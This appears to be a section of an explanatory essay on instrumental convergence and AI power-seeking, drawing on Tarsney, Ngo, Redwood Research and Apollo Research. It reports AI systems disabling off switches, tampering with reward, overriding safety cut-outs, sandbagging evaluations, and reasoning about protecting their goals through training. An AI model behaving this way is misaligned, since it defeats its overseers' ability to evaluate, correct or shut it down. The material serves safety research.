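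The general usefulness of power is a much better predictor of an agent's behaviour when the agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximiser can do no better than absolute power, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many competing agents, where even the most powerful can't hope to come close to absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out some desirable ways of life. In such a world, knowing that power is generally useful may not help us much in predicting what an agent will do.

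An agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent has the power to get its preferred outcome only if the others can't prevent it. The heating planner can buy a generator without taking anything from the owner, but disabling the owner's off switch directly reduces the owner's power.

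Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Training might reliably produce an aversion to seeking power, for example, in which case it would be wrong to start by assuming ignorance about their goals. Tarsney also reports that the philosopher David Thorstad examined the theorems from reinforcement learning and found that they don't strongly support worries about catastrophe. Together, the theorems and Tarsney's results give good reason to think that power is useful for many goals. They don't show which goals training produces or what an agent would have to give up to gain power, and these two factors largely determine whether the agent pursues it.

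### How far ahead trained agents look

Richard Ngo argues that useful intermediate goals lead to dangerous behaviour only in agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from them. Even a superintelligent system might have only small-scale goals, or might follow rules about its own conduct that don't refer to distant outcomes. The one-day heating planner has a small-scale goal, so even if it were excellent at its job, it would gain only 13 minutes from the generator.

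An agent trained on short tasks may still learn large-scale goals. Ngo points out that people evolved in fairly limited surroundings, yet some now try to influence the whole world or care about what happens several centuries from now. An agent's goals refer to its concepts, which may apply on a much larger scale than anything it met in training. If training always rewarded an agent for gathering resources, it might come to want as many resources as possible. Developers also have commercial reasons to encourage long horizons, since a system that runs a company has to weigh effects over years.

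Agents may not need long horizons to gain power. As Ngo notes, humans took over the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead. Many people each made a slightly better tool or explored slightly further, and evolution had given them a drive to seek power for its own sake. If training gave AI systems a similar drive, they might accumulate power together even if each planned only a short way ahead. People might also hand power to systems that never sought it.

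Whether language models seek power may depend on what reinforcement learning adds to text prediction. *power seeking agents will likely be developed*, a forum essay, argues that instrumental convergence doesn't apply to pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text. Pretraining alone gives a model no reason to gather resources, although the model can write the words of a character who does. The essay predicts that reinforcement learning on long tasks will turn models into agents that choose actions for their results, which would motivate power-seeking. This is an argument about what training favours, and the essay says that the leading models of its time were still largely text simulators.

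An agent that wants to score well in training could have a short or a long time horizon. Redwood Research distinguishes wanting a high reward on the current episode (one attempt at a task) from wanting each action to be reinforced or wanting to be deployed. A model that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from power it would obtain afterwards, but one that wants to be deployed has a reason to care about what happens long after its task ends.

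Anders, in *are ais more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, gives a reason to expect longer horizons. Human writing often refers to an AI by its model's name, as though every running copy were one individual. A language model that has learned this way of speaking may start reinforcement learning inclined to pursue reward for all the copies that share its weights. This is plausible, but later training may strengthen or weaken that inclination.

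### Harm without a plan

A system can also do great damage without satisfying any of the premises about planning. Suppose a feedback controller keeps a lake at a constant level by opening the gates of a dam. During a storm, 900 cubic metres of water flow into the lake every second, so the controller lets 900 out. The river below can carry only 400, so the valley floods. The lake may have had room for another 18 million cubic metres, enough to store the excess for ten hours, but using it would have raised the level above the set point. The controller works perfectly, but its designers chose the wrong quantity to hold constant and gave it powerful equipment.

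Controllers can also use up resources by working against each other. Suppose it is 20 degrees outdoors, and a room has a heater set to 21 and an equally strong air conditioner set to 19, both with integral action. At 20 degrees, each has a persistent error of one degree, so each increases its output until both run at full power. The room stays at 20 degrees, the temperature it would have had with both machines off. Neither machine has any information about the other, though an observer might think they were competing for electricity.

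A controller in runaway feedback, such as the miswired heating unit, keeps going until its equipment reaches its limit or breaks. The harm it does therefore depends mainly on how powerful that equipment is and how quickly someone intervenes. Language-model agents may have a related problem. For example, small models drove one of two levels far past its target.

A feedback controller may be surprisingly hard to overrule while it is running, because it counteracts changes to the quantity it controls. If someone opens a window because the room is stuffy, the thermostat turns up the heat. But it does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off or turning down the dial, whereas a planner with a long horizon may have a reason to resist such interference. An off switch is therefore a good safeguard against a bad controller if someone notices the problem in time, but a less reliable one against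 a bad planner.

Language-model agents can cause another kind of harm without seeking power, when they ignore what they know about an action's consequences. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes consequence knowledge, where a model can explain what would happen, from consequence salience, where that knowledge constrains what it does at the time. After a long effort to get past an obstacle, an agent may give little weight to the damage its next step would cause. In the heating example, an agent that has spent hours trying to restart a furnace might override a safety cut-out, even though it would correctly describe the danger if asked.

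Researchers could test this distinction by asking a model about the effects of a harmful action and separately recording whether it takes that action near the end of a long task. If it predicts the harm and acts anyway, it may have planned the harm as a means to its goal, or the prediction may have played no part in its choice. Changing the task so that the harm no longer serves the goal would help to tell these apart. A planner would then look for another way to finish the task, while an agent that ignores consequences might do the same damage again.

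### Signs of instrumental reasoning in language models

Several kinds of evidence from trained models bear on individual premises, but none establishes all five. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes training language models by reinforcement learning on four games, each with a loophole in its design. The loopholes involved obeying rules only in certain contexts, satisfying a proxy for the real aim, tampering with the reward, and having the model evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

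This shows that training can lead models to effective methods that nobody intended, which makes it more plausible that they would learn to gain power if power raised their scores. But exploiting a loophole within a game differs from seeking something useful for many goals. Of the four cases, tampering with the reward comes closest to that, because controlling its own scoring helps a model on any task that uses the score. The model could still have learned to tamper as a habit specific to that game.

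Goals in the prompt matter too. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly in an evaluation to avoid losing capabilities that it needed for a long-term goal. It deceived less often than the earlier model o3, and the goals in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) significantly affected its deceptive behaviour. A prompt may thus give a model an objective and a time horizon that it would not otherwise have had. People who deploy such models can't rule out power-seeking by testing them only without a strong goal.

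More recent evidence comes from *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). While reading records of standard tests, Højmark and Newman, of Apollo Research, noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its present actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that developers might train on its output and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. They hadn't tried to elicit it, and it happened in tests that didn't mention training or future models.

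The finding bears most directly on the horizon because, at least in its written reasoning, the model sometimes considers consequences beyond its current task when deciding how to act. This behaviour also resembles a drive that Omohundro predicted, in which agents protect their current goals. In the examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that its developers shared the goals it was protecting. But a model with goals that its developers didn't want could reason in the same way. It could behave well during training so that training didn't change those goals, and pursue them afterwards.

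Højmark and Newman think the reasoning most likely grew out of two habits the model acquired in reinforcement learning, seeking reward and reasoning at length about the test or training it was in. If so, a model that starts by considering what the scoring rewards can end up considering how the scoring will change it. Its horizon would then have grown longer without anyone training for that.

GLM-5.3 reasoned about effects on future training only occasionally, and a model can write that it is considering such an effect when something else determines its action. It may also have picked up the idea from human discussions of AI training. To test whether this reasoning affects its actions, researchers could tell the model in some runs that nobody will ever train on its output, and check whether it acts differently. In the examples that Højmark and Newman describe, the model did not seek resources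 or resist being switched off, so the finding supports the premises about comparing consequences and looking ahead more than a prediction of power-seeking.

Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for this kind of reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model. A model that protected its goals during training might look normal in a test at the end.
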